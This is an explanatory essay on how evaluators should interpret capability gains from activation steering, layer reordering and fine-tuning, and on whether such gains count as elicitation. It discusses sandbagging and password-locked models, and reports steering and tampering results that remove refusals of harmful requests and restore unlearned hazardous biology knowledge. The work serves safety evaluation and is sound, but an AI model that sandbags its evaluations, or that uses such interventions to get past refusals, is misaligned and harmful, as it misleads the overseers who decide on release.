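# When changing a model's internal activations counts as eliciting its capabilities

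## Capability, elicitation and interventions inside a model

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of calculations, and turns the result back into text. Most evaluators work only with the text, typing a question and scoring the reply. An evaluator with access to the model itself can also change the numbers partway through the calculations, and the changed model sometimes solves tasks that the unchanged one fails. Researchers often call this elicitation, meaning that the change got the model to show a capability it already had rather than teaching it a new one. A capability here is a task that a model can do reliably under some stated conditions of use. The term elicitation is sometimes correct, but in other cases the change itself supplied the ability.

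GPT2-Medium, a small language model from 2019, fails the question "What is the capital of Poland?" if its next word must be "Warsaw" to count as correct. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted a suitable vector, a list of numbers, partway through the network. This raised the share of expected answers from 5.6% to 33.0% across a set of such questions about world capitals.

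Without the vector, GPT2-Medium answers "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", which is correct but in the wrong format. The vector changed only the form of the reply, and only some of the time, so the higher score is not evidence that it taught the model geography. This case is easy to interpret only because the unmodified model's output already contains the right answer. If the model had produced nonsense without the vector and "Warsaw" with it, the score would have risen by the same amount, but the evaluator would find it much harder to tell what the rise meant.

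### Inside the network

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream, and the numbers in it are activations. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a score for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. In a seven-billion-weight model that Shih, Winnicki and Darve study in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token.

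Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same for every question. The model computes its activations anew each time from the weights and the question. An internal intervention is any change to this computation made inside the network while the model runs, rather than through the input text, that leaves the stored weights unchanged.

The commonest internal intervention is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector (the steering vector) to the activations at one or more layers. Write h for the residual stream at some layer and token, v for a direction and α for the strength of the push:

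h → h + αv

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers add αv, where v is a unit vector, at layer 40 for every token. The model always picks its highest-scoring next token, so only α can explain a difference between two outputs. A run with α = 0 serves as the control.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) argues for choosing the layer and strength of steering together, because steering can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change, and the damage varies sharply with both. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that a vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL write about weddings more than 90% of the time, up from about 2%. It also reports that a "Love" minus "Hate" vector, tested on a set of hostile forum posts, reduced measured toxicity only from 0.323 to 0.305 and raised the score for unnatural text from 19.3 to 48.0.

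Adding moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. An evaluator may prefer to fix where it ends up. If v has length one, the dot product h·v is the coordinate of h along v, that is, how far h reaches in that direction. The next formula removes this coordinate and writes in a chosen value t:

h → h − (h·v)v + tv

The intervention sets the activation's component along v to t and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Setting t = 0 removes the component along v. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measure t in the activations of a model that is answering honestly, then set the component to that value in a model that is hiding what it can do.

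It is also possible to leave the activations alone and change the order of the layers. A layer takes in an array of numbers and returns one of the same shape, so any layer can follow any other, at least mechanically. A model with D layers normally computes

F = f<sub>D−1</sub> ∘ … ∘ f<sub>1</sub> ∘ f<sub>0</sub>

where the function on the right runs first. In the notation of *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a program is a list of layer numbers. For a model with six layers the program (0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 5) skips layer 2 and runs layer 4 twice, which gives f<sub>5</sub> ∘ f<sub>4</sub> ∘ f<sub>4</sub> ∘ f<sub>3</sub> ∘ f<sub>1</sub> ∘ f<sub>0</sub>. When the normal order gets a question wrong and the new order gets it right, the new order is a "rescuing program" for that question. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) permits skips and repeats of blocks of one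 to four layers. Nothing enters the network from outside except an order. Somebody has to find the order, though, and there are a great many to look through.

### Where the vector comes from

Both vector formulas need a vector v. To compute it, the evaluator usually runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in some respect, averages each set's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other.

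Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands. Two prompts in set A give activations (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average (4, 2). Two prompts in set B give (1, −1) and (1, −3), which average (1, −2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(9 + 16) = 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average of set A has a component of 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4 along v, and the average of set B has a component of 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1. Two new prompts give the following results.

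| Activation h | Coordinate h·v | After adding 5v | After setting the coordinate to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5), coordinate 7 | (3.2, 2.6), coordinate 4 |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, 3), coordinate 3 | (1.6, 3.8), coordinate 4 |

The addition moves one prompt's coordinate well past those of set A and leaves the other's short of them. Setting the coordinate directly gives both prompts set A's average value.

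Subtracting one set of activations from another keeps every difference between the two sets, including those the evaluator never thought of. *COMPASS* (2026) builds a "correctness direction" from questions that a model answered rightly and questions it answered wrongly. The right answers tended to begin with the word "To" and the wrong ones with a dollar sign. Steering along that direction might make the model more correct, or it might make the model open with "To", perhaps as the start of a worked solution, which an evaluator could have requested in the prompt. Steering along a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones also may not correct the wrong ones. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports tests on 512 problems in which steering towards correctness improved some answers and made others worse, with no consistent gain. Steering at more positions changed more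 answers, and mainly increased the number that got worse.

The two sets of examples can come from different models. For one maths vector in *RealControlBench* (2026), the good examples are correct solutions by GPT-5.1, and the bad ones are attempts by the steered model, which is much weaker.

### Prompts, samples and training

An evaluator has cheaper things to try before reaching into a network. Text prompting changes only the words that go into the model: a clearer instruction, a few solved examples, a request to reason step by step. Sampling draws several answers from the unchanged model at random. The usual score for it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

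pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that is wrong nine times in ten has a pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct) of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. To benefit from this, a user needs a checker to pick one answer out of several, such as a test suite or a vote among the answers.

A model can have a high pass@k without being reliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. In one condition, it solves nine tasks on every attempt. In another, it solves nine at least once but none on all four attempts. Its pass@4, the share of tasks solved at least once, is 90% in both conditions, but the share solved every time falls from 90% to zero.

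Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples. Given enough data, it can teach a model new abilities, but it can also elicit ones the model already has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. On tasks that required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. One example is unlikely to have taught a model to program, so the fine-tuning probably elicited an ability the model already had.

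### What it is to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea about human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which the model answers the relevant questions correctly whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task.

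"Trying" here makes no claim about whether the model has a mind, and Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the question changes in a way that bears on the task, and stay the same when only the wording changes. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" counts as trying to add if its answer changes when 23 becomes 24 but not when "plus" replaces "+". It would fail the test if the prompt had told it to output 57 whatever the question, because the answer would then come from that instruction rather than the sum.

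The word "reliably" also matters. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. With enough samples, its pass@k approaches 1 on any question, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

This account explains the Warsaw case well. GPT2-Medium was writing a sentence when the test required a word, and the vector got it to attempt the task that the researchers were scoring. But the phrase "some set of background conditions" is too broad, because it doesn't specify what an evaluator may include. Greenblatt and colleagues face the same problem with prompts. They allow any "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Most readers will agree with this distinction because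 they can read both prompts, whereas nobody can tell by reading a vector of 3,584 numbers whether it is more like the request or the dictionary.

Defining where the model stops doesn't clearly settle which interventions count as elicitation. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture. Prompts and sampling methods are then outside it, and fine-tuning produces a different model, though if very little fine-tuning suffices, they take that as indirect evidence about the original. A steering vector is hard to classify under this definition. It changes no stored weights, so it looks like a background condition, as a prompt is. But many layers already contain a bias, a set of weights they add regardless of the input, and a network that adds the same vector on every run behaves just like one with a slightly different bias. Described that way, steering is a very small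 fine-tune. Repeating a layer is also hard to classify, because it changes no weights but arguably changes the architecture.

A definition doesn't help much either. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) divides capabilities into latent ones, which steering or prompting can bring out, and absent ones, which need training. By this definition, every successful steering vector counts as elicitation. But steering vectors can themselves be trained. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that trained vectors improved maths performance, from 27.5% to 35.0% on one benchmark, and the definition doesn't make clear whether those abilities were latent or absent.

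It seems more promising to ask what the added vector could have contributed. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single constant vector makes a model produce antonyms in both directions, so the same vector v must take "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot". The vector cannot contain this mapping as a simple shift from one word's position to the other's, because adding v twice would then lead back to the start, which means 2v = 0 and v would be zero. Instead, it triggers a computation in the model's middle layers, and the model supplies the words.

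That is good evidence of elicitation, but it does not show that the model is working in its normal way. Shih and colleagues gave a Llama model English-to-Spanish examples with the translations shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", and added a vector to the activations at the eighth block of layers. The vector helped the correct answer 82% as much as copying in activations from an unshuffled prompt at that block and all later ones. But it was 26 times as large as the typical natural difference between the two prompts at that point, and when scaled down to the natural size it had almost no effect. In a second model, on a tense-changing task, the vector was 77 times as large as the natural difference. The vector is unlikely to have contained the Spanish words, since the same one was used for 64 different test prompts. Still, it did not recreate the state the model is in at that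 layer when it translates unaided.

Both arguments depend on using the same vector for every question. They don't hold when someone uses the correct answer to choose the intervention separately for each question. That gives an oracle result, and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) rules out this approach for real use.

### What hangs on the answer

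Developers decide whether to release a model partly on evidence of what it cannot do. If evaluators miss a capability, the safety judgement is too lenient, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the resulting decisions could be catastrophic. Le and colleagues point out that tests through text alone can only set a lower limit on what a model can do. This is most worrying when a model sandbags, meaning that it scores below its ability on an evaluation, either deliberately or because someone trained it to. A sandbagging model and an incapable one can give the same answers, but an evaluator with access to the activations has some chance of telling them apart.

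The opposite mistake is to count every answer the model gets right only after an intervention as a capability, which makes the judgement too strict. The evaluator will then credit the model with things that no user could get out of it, and with information that the vector supplied. As a result, the developer may withhold a useful model over a danger that arises only in the evaluator's experiments.

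## Deciding what the evaluation claims and who could intervene

Suppose an evaluator finds a steering vector that raises a model's score on some programming tasks from 20% to 60%. Whether the developer should worry depends on what the evaluator takes the result to show. She might conclude that the network already contains the computation the tasks need (the network claim), that someone who holds the weights can get working programs out of the model (the weights claim), or that an ordinary user can get them by prompting it (the text claim). These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless as evidence for another.

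### What each claim needs

The network claim doesn't depend on how awkward the intervention is, so a vector that took a month to find counts as much as one that took a minute. But the evaluator has to show that the vector didn't supply the ability. If she built it from another model's correct programs, or chose it because it gave the right answers, some of the 40-point gain may come from her rather than the network.

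She also has to separate inability from refusal. A model that refuses to write a program scores zero, just like a model that can't write it, so a vector that only stops the refusals can raise the score a lot. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss. It asked OpenAI for refusal rates from before and after fine-tuning, and to specify which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of capability.

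The weights claim requires a procedure that a person with the weights can follow from start to finish, including the search for the vector, and that works on tasks not used in the search. It doesn't require the network claim to be true, because someone who wants a working program doesn't care whether the ability was already in the network or came from a week of fine-tuning. So learning that the ability would be new is little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. It is more reassuring if only an expert programmer could have built the vector, because that person could have written the program anyway.

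To claim that users can elicit a capability through text, an evaluator has to produce a prompt, or a method of writing prompts, that works on the model as deployed, with the developer's filters and limits in place. A steering result may be a good reason to look for such a prompt, but it doesn't replace one.

A working prompt is also nearly enough to establish the weights claim, since anyone with the weights can use the same prompt. It doesn't establish the network claim, because the ability might come from the prompt, as it would with the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues rule out.

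### Who can reach inside a model

| Actor | Prompts and samples | Fine-tuning | Changing activations or layer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer with text access | Yes, within the service's limits | Only if the developer offers it as a service | No |
| Holder of open weights | Yes | Yes, given data and hardware | Yes, given hardware |
| Thief of closed weights | Yes | Yes, given data and hardware | Yes, given hardware and software that runs the model |

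Unlike the others, the customer can only type prompts, so she can't add a vector at layer 40 or run a layer twice. But the developer can build the vector into the service. Customers would then get the steered behaviour by asking an ordinary question, so the text claim would be true of the product even if no prompt could get the same behaviour from the unsteered model.

People who steal a model's weights can run the same interventions as people who download open weights, but a thief has to get the model running without the developer's help and may have to hide while doing so. Open weights are available to everyone at once, including people with large budgets and people who will later invent better methods.

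Because weights can be stolen, a developer also has to consider people who aren't its customers. METR's (2024) example protocol for testing whether models could cause harm autonomously includes the case of someone who steals the weights and then prompts or fine-tunes the model. Under the protocol, the decision to possess the weights at all may need its own safety threshold, separate from the decision to deploy the model.

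Outside evaluators don't fit in the table because what they can do depends on the access the developer gives them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving them at least a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and switching off the safeguards that act while it runs. This removes refusals and filters from the test, but an evaluator with only this access is still limited to typing questions and reading answers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a closer arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models on site in a secure environment. Evaluators should state their level of access beside their results, since failing to find a capability through text is weaker evidence that it is absent than failing to find it with access to the weights.

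### What makes a result deployable

A deployable result is a score obtained with only the information, access and compute that a stated user would have at the time of use. The choice of user matters because the same steering vector can give a deployable result for the developer but not for the customer, who has no way to add it.

Published results most easily go wrong by relying on information that the person intervening wouldn't have. For example, a method might try fifty vectors on each question and keep whichever one produces a correct answer. A programmer with a test suite can use this method, because she can run all fifty programs and see which passes. Someone asking a factual question can't, because he would already need to know the answer, so for him the same score is an oracle result. Even the programmer has to use tests she would really have, not the hidden tests the evaluator uses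 for scoring.

The user must also be able to afford the method. A vector found once and reused for every question may cost almost nothing per question, whereas a new search for each question incurs the full cost every time. METR's 2024 protocol offers one way to set a budget for dangerous tasks, allowing the model computation worth at least twice what a human would be paid to do the task. Such a budget may cover many attempts. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests permitting many attempts when the threat makes them relevant, as in coding, where an attacker can discard the programs that don't run.

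The intervention then has to succeed on new inputs. In METR's protocol, the team improves its methods on one set of tasks and takes the score from another. Without that separation, an evaluator who tries enough layers and intervention strengths will find a combination that happens to work on her questions.

Finally, the user must be able to tolerate the side effects. A company that serves millions of customers will accept much less damage to the model's other abilities than a thief who wants one task done. An evaluator who calls the damage tolerable therefore has to say which user would tolerate it.

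### Steered states that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that if adding a vector stops a model from refusing, it doesn't follow that some prompt would stop it too. Researchers often treat steering results as evidence about prompts in this way. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove that, under certain assumptions, steering puts the model, with probability one, into an internal state that no prompt produces.

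The proof relies on the fact that a model can receive only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and prompt length are limited. At any given layer and token position, these prompts produce finitely many activations in a continuous space. Suppose the residual stream were a single number and the model accepted only three prompts, with activations of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.7. Adding v would turn one prompt's activation into another's only if v were exactly ±0.8, ±1.7 or ±2.5. Someone who picks v at random from a continuous range has zero probability of picking one of these six values.

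A real model needs more care, because its activations depend on its weights in a complicated way. Write Θ for the weights and take two different prompts. Let a(Θ) be the activation that one of them produces normally, and b(Θ, v) the activation that the other produces under steering with v. The squared distance between them is

g(Θ, v) = ‖a(Θ) − b(Θ, v)‖²

and the two states match only where g = 0. For common designs of model, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw lands in it with probability zero. So it is enough to find one place where g isn't zero. With v = 0 there is no steering, and g is just the distance between the normal activations of two different prompts. Earlier work had already shown that this distance isn't zero everywhere, and that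 ordinary training doesn't spoil the argument.

That deals with random vectors, which hardly anyone uses in practice. The usual vector is a difference between average activations, so it depends on Θ and could conceivably line up with the natural states. For this case, Mishra and colleagues construct artificial weights at which g isn't zero, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. They assume that the example prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The second assumption fails in practice because chat models usually put the same opening tokens on every prompt, although a slightly different construction could probably fix this. Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector designed to land exactly on a natural state. It can succeed at one token, but at the next token the two states almost surely differ again.

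The experiments used three small models, the largest with about a billion weights. Mishra and colleagues tested a vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They first tried to work backwards from activations to a prompt by testing every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one whose activations matched, and repeating this at each later position. This recovered the original prompts from normal activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model gave its unsteered answer to it.

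They then put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. With enough examples, a Llama model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, which suggests that the examples and the vector worked differently.

### What the result leaves open

Even if no prompt can reproduce an internal state exactly, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour. The earlier work on which the proof depends also implies that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations. So "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is 23 plus 34?" put a model into different internal states, yet a competent model answers 57 to both. At each step the model picks one token from a finite list, so a great many different states must lead to the same token.

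Mishra and colleagues found examples of this when they told a Llama model to copy out a steered answer word for word. Nobody learned anything new from the model, because the prompt already contained the answer, but the model produced the same output while its activations stayed different from the steered ones.

They also compared steering with a simple text-only method on 572 harmful requests. Llama-3-8B complied with 3.8% of the requests normally, 92.8% under the text method and 99.0% under steering. In five of the seven models they tested, the text method came within seven percentage points of steering. The largest exception was a version of Llama-3-8B specially trained to resist manipulation, where the text method scored 0% and steering scored 91%. For that model, the steering result supports the weights claim but doesn't directly support the text claim, though a different text method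 might still work. The scoring only searched replies for stock refusal phrases, so the figures show how often a model complied, not whether its answers were competent.

The proof also doesn't address near misses. In the one-number example, v = 0.79 takes 0.2 to 0.99. No prompt produces 0.99, but it is so close to 1.0 that the model would probably behave the same way in both states. Mishra and colleagues leave this question of closeness for future work. In their measurements, the steered states were far from the natural ones they tried, and Shih and colleagues' oversized translation vector also suggests a gap. But prompts of one length and some batches of examples are a very small part of what a user could type.

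The proof also doesn't cover the rounding that every computer applies to activations. Rounding makes exact matches possible in principle, although a heavily rounded version of a Llama model gave similar results in the experiments. The proof is about adding vectors, so it doesn't directly apply to running the layers in a different order.

### Tampering as a cautious estimate

A steering result can't prove that a working prompt exists, but it might make it more likely that one does. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) think that evaluators should use internal access for this purpose. Like Le and colleagues, they think text tests set only a lower limit on what a model can do, since nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Engineers test buildings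 under greater loads than they will ever carry, and Che and colleagues propose testing language models in a similar way, by tampering with their activations or weights.

They tested the proposal on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight published "unlearning" methods to train the model to lose hazardous biological knowledge, and saved copies during training. With one more model from earlier work, this gave 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five text methods and six kinds of tampering, two of which perturbed the model's activations and four of which changed its weights. Each method had to find a single change that worked across questions, so that a success would reflect what the model knew rather than an answer the method had forced.

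The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method lowered this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best text method then raised it to 28%, and the best tampering method raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used only text methods would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best text method. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also supplied a text method that most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning was light, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A smaller study of nine models trained to refuse harmful requests had similar results.

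This strong record is for fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The methods that perturbed activations tended to succeed on the same models as the text methods, so their results give some information about how prompts will perform, but Che and colleagues take their cautious estimate from fine-tuning. When they predicted the worst text result from four other results, including tampering results among the four raised the correlation only modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because the private method did better on five models. All of these results come from models derived from a single eight-billion-weight model, and larger models may behave differently.

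Che and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. The specially trained Llama model's result was 0% under text and 91% under steering. Mishra and colleagues see this as a warning against inferring a text vulnerability from an internal one. Che and colleagues could see the gap as the margin that a cautious test is supposed to have. If the developer plans to publish the weights, 91% is the relevant figure, because anybody will be able to add the vector. If customers can only type, 91% is a reason to search harder for prompts, but reporting it as the risk those customers pose would be a mistake. Mishra and colleagues recommend publishing the text and internal results separately, which seems right and is compatible with Che and colleagues' argument.

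### Whose abilities the rules tell evaluators to match

Official rules and company policies mostly describe elicitation in terms of the people the evaluator stands in for. The clearest case is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

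The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what developers who sign the Code must do. They must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Its examples are adjustments to computation and rate limits, scaffolding (software that lets a model work in steps), tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Only fine-tuning changes the model's internals, and none of the examples edits activations directly. But the duty to match misusers seems to go beyond these examples. If a developer publishes a model's weights, potential misusers can steer the model, so an evaluator who never tries steering hasn't matched their capabilities.

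In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities before deployment. Its danger thresholds specify who the model would be helping. In biology and chemistry, a model can reach the "High" level by giving meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training, and the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model sandbags, OpenAI's listed response is to find an elicitation approach that overcomes this, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Internal interventions are an obvious candidate for such an approach. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, and notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the evaluations.

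OpenAI applied the framework in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, when it announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It found that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The finding is properly conditional, but readers need to know which tools and whose access it means to decide whether it applies to customers. The framework may also change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

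METR's 2024 protocol calls for repeated rounds of fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, but that list doesn't mention activations. Under the protocol, an evaluator has done enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. This test is also useful for internal interventions. The evaluator should have tried a published steering method if another team could download it and raise the score in an afternoon, but leaving out an improvement is easier to defend if finding it would take a long search with no assurance of success.

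Matching the resources of potential misusers is hardest when a model's weights are open. In its review of the gpt-oss tests, METR asked OpenAI to specify how much compute, expertise and data it assumed low-resource actors would have. An evaluator can match a description like that, but not everyone who might download the model. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research defines a "bounding adversary" as an evaluator's stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the real actor it replaces, and doubts that any developer could produce one for the whole machine learning research community. Redwood suggests forecasting how elicitation will improve and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. If a repeat evaluation gives a worrying result, the developer of a closed model can restrict access, while the developer of an open-weight model can warn people but can't recall the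 copies they have downloaded.

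## Checking whether the ability comes from the model or from the intervention

The claim that the model already contained the ability is false if the vector supplied it. An evaluator who adjusted the vector until the model scored well on some questions can't tell from that score whether the vector contains the answers, contains a general method for finding them, or only gets the model to start answering in the right way.

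### How much a steering vector can hold

It is tempting to argue that a steering vector is too small to hold an ability. A seven-billion-weight model has about two million times as many numbers as a vector of 3,584. But answers take up very little room. If a computer stores each number in 16 bits, the vector can hold at most

3,584 × 16 = 57,344 bits

Recording the answer to a four-choice question takes 2 bits, so the answer key to 1,000 such questions takes 2,000 bits. The vector has room for 28 copies of that key.

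A network probably couldn't use the vector's full capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate the vector would hold 7,168 bits, still more than three times the size of the answer key. Their estimate is for whole models, though, and a single vector is poorly suited to storing an answer key. The model adds the same numbers whatever the question is, so its later layers would have to recognise each question and pick out the matching answer. That sounds difficult, but an evaluator can't safely assume it won't happen, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

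She can avoid the problem by scoring the vector on questions she didn't use to fit it, where a memorised key is useless. But the vector could still contain a memorised method, which would work on new questions too. A method as short as "pick the longest option" might do well on a badly written test. A real procedure, such as long multiplication, is longer but would also fit easily into 57,344 bits, or 7 kilobytes. Held-out questions are therefore necessary, but the evaluator still has to find out whether the fitting taught the model a skill.

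### Counting what training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps it with new data. The method was developed for fine-tuning, but the same calculation should be possible for a trained steering vector, since that is also a small set of trained numbers.

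It starts from how much each correct answer surprises the model. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, its loss is −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. An answer with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one the model is certain of costs nothing. The evaluator goes through n training examples in order and records the loss on each one just before the model trains on it. The sum is the minimum description length:

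MDL = ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>

She then finishes the training, with as many further passes through the data as it needs, and measures the average loss on new questions, L<sub>test</sub>. The excess description length is

EDL = MDL − n × L<sub>test</sub>

Suppose Bob has the questions and a copy of the untrained model, and Alice wants to send him the answers. She can do this in MDL bits if they both train their copies on each answer as it arrives. With the finished model, sending n new answers would take n × L<sub>test</sub> bits. The difference between the two totals is how much the model learned from Alice's message that it can use elsewhere.

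A memorised answer key adds nothing to EDL. If someone picks the answers to 1,000 four-choice questions at random, the model can't predict any of them before seeing it, so each takes 2 bits to encode and the MDL is 2,000 bits. By the end of training the model may have memorised all 1,000, but 1,000 new random answers would still take 2,000 bits, so the EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0.

To separate elicitation from teaching, Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. One of their simplified models treats learning as collecting coupons. Suppose a task involves 100 separate facts and each question tests one of them at random. A model that hasn't met a fact guesses among four options, at a cost of 2 bits, and a model that has met it always answers correctly. After n examples, about e<sup>−n/100</sup> of the facts are still unknown, which for n = 100 is 36.8%.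 The losses recorded along the way then add up to 200 × (1 − 0.368) = 126.4 bits. New questions cost an average of 2 × 0.368 = 0.736 bits, or 73.6 bits for a hundred, so the EDL is 52.8 bits. For K facts that each save Δ bits once the model knows them, the general formula is

EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e<sup>−n/K</sup>]

Now suppose a model already stores all 100 facts but can't yet interpret the questions, which have four possible readings that each give a different answer. The first example takes 2 bits to encode and identifies the correct reading, so every later example takes 0 bits. The EDL is 2 bits however many examples follow.

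| Training examples | Facts met by the taught model | EDL per example, taught | EDL per example, elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.09 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 50 | 39% | 0.36 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 0.53 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 179 | 83% | 0.60 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 500 | 99% | 0.38 bits | 0.004 bits |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.20 bits | 0.002 bits |

When the model has to learn the facts, the value of each additional example rises until about 179 examples, then falls once most examples repeat something the model already knows. When the model only has to learn which of its abilities to use, the value falls from the start.

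Real curves are harder to interpret because a model usually learns the format of an answer before the substance. This can make EDL per example drop early even in a task the model really has to learn. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so curves from different methods aren't directly comparable. The theory doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts.

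The measure seems to work on real models. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Donoway and colleagues also describe a more direct test, in which researchers first teach the model a skill such as multiplication. Later training on a task that needs the skill then looks like elicitation, and the information required falls by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

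That work also gives some idea of how much a small set of trained numbers can learn. When a task requires new knowledge, such a set starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once it has to learn more than about 1 bit per number. If steering vectors behave similarly, a vector of 3,584 numbers could learn a few thousand bits of a new skill before it did worse than full fine-tuning. No theory explains the threshold yet, but it gives no reason to think a vector is too small to teach a model anything.

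### When smallness is evidence

When an intervention is very small, its size is a useful argument that the ability comes from the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

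At 16 bits each, ten weights hold at most 160 bits, enough for the answers to 80 four-choice questions, and a hundred hold at most 1,600 bits. The researchers picked the weights at random, so their positions add no information. The weights might still hold a short rule like "pick the longest option", but ten numbers seem too few to teach a model science. An evaluator whose full steering vector works could try a similar test by allowing only 100 of the vector's 3,584 numbers to differ from zero. If most of the gain remains, the case for elicitation is stronger.

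A researcher can also train the intervention on fewer examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes steering vectors that were each trained on one prompt. One of them made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with 93.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test set. A single example can't have contained replies to all the other requests, so the model must have supplied the content of those replies.

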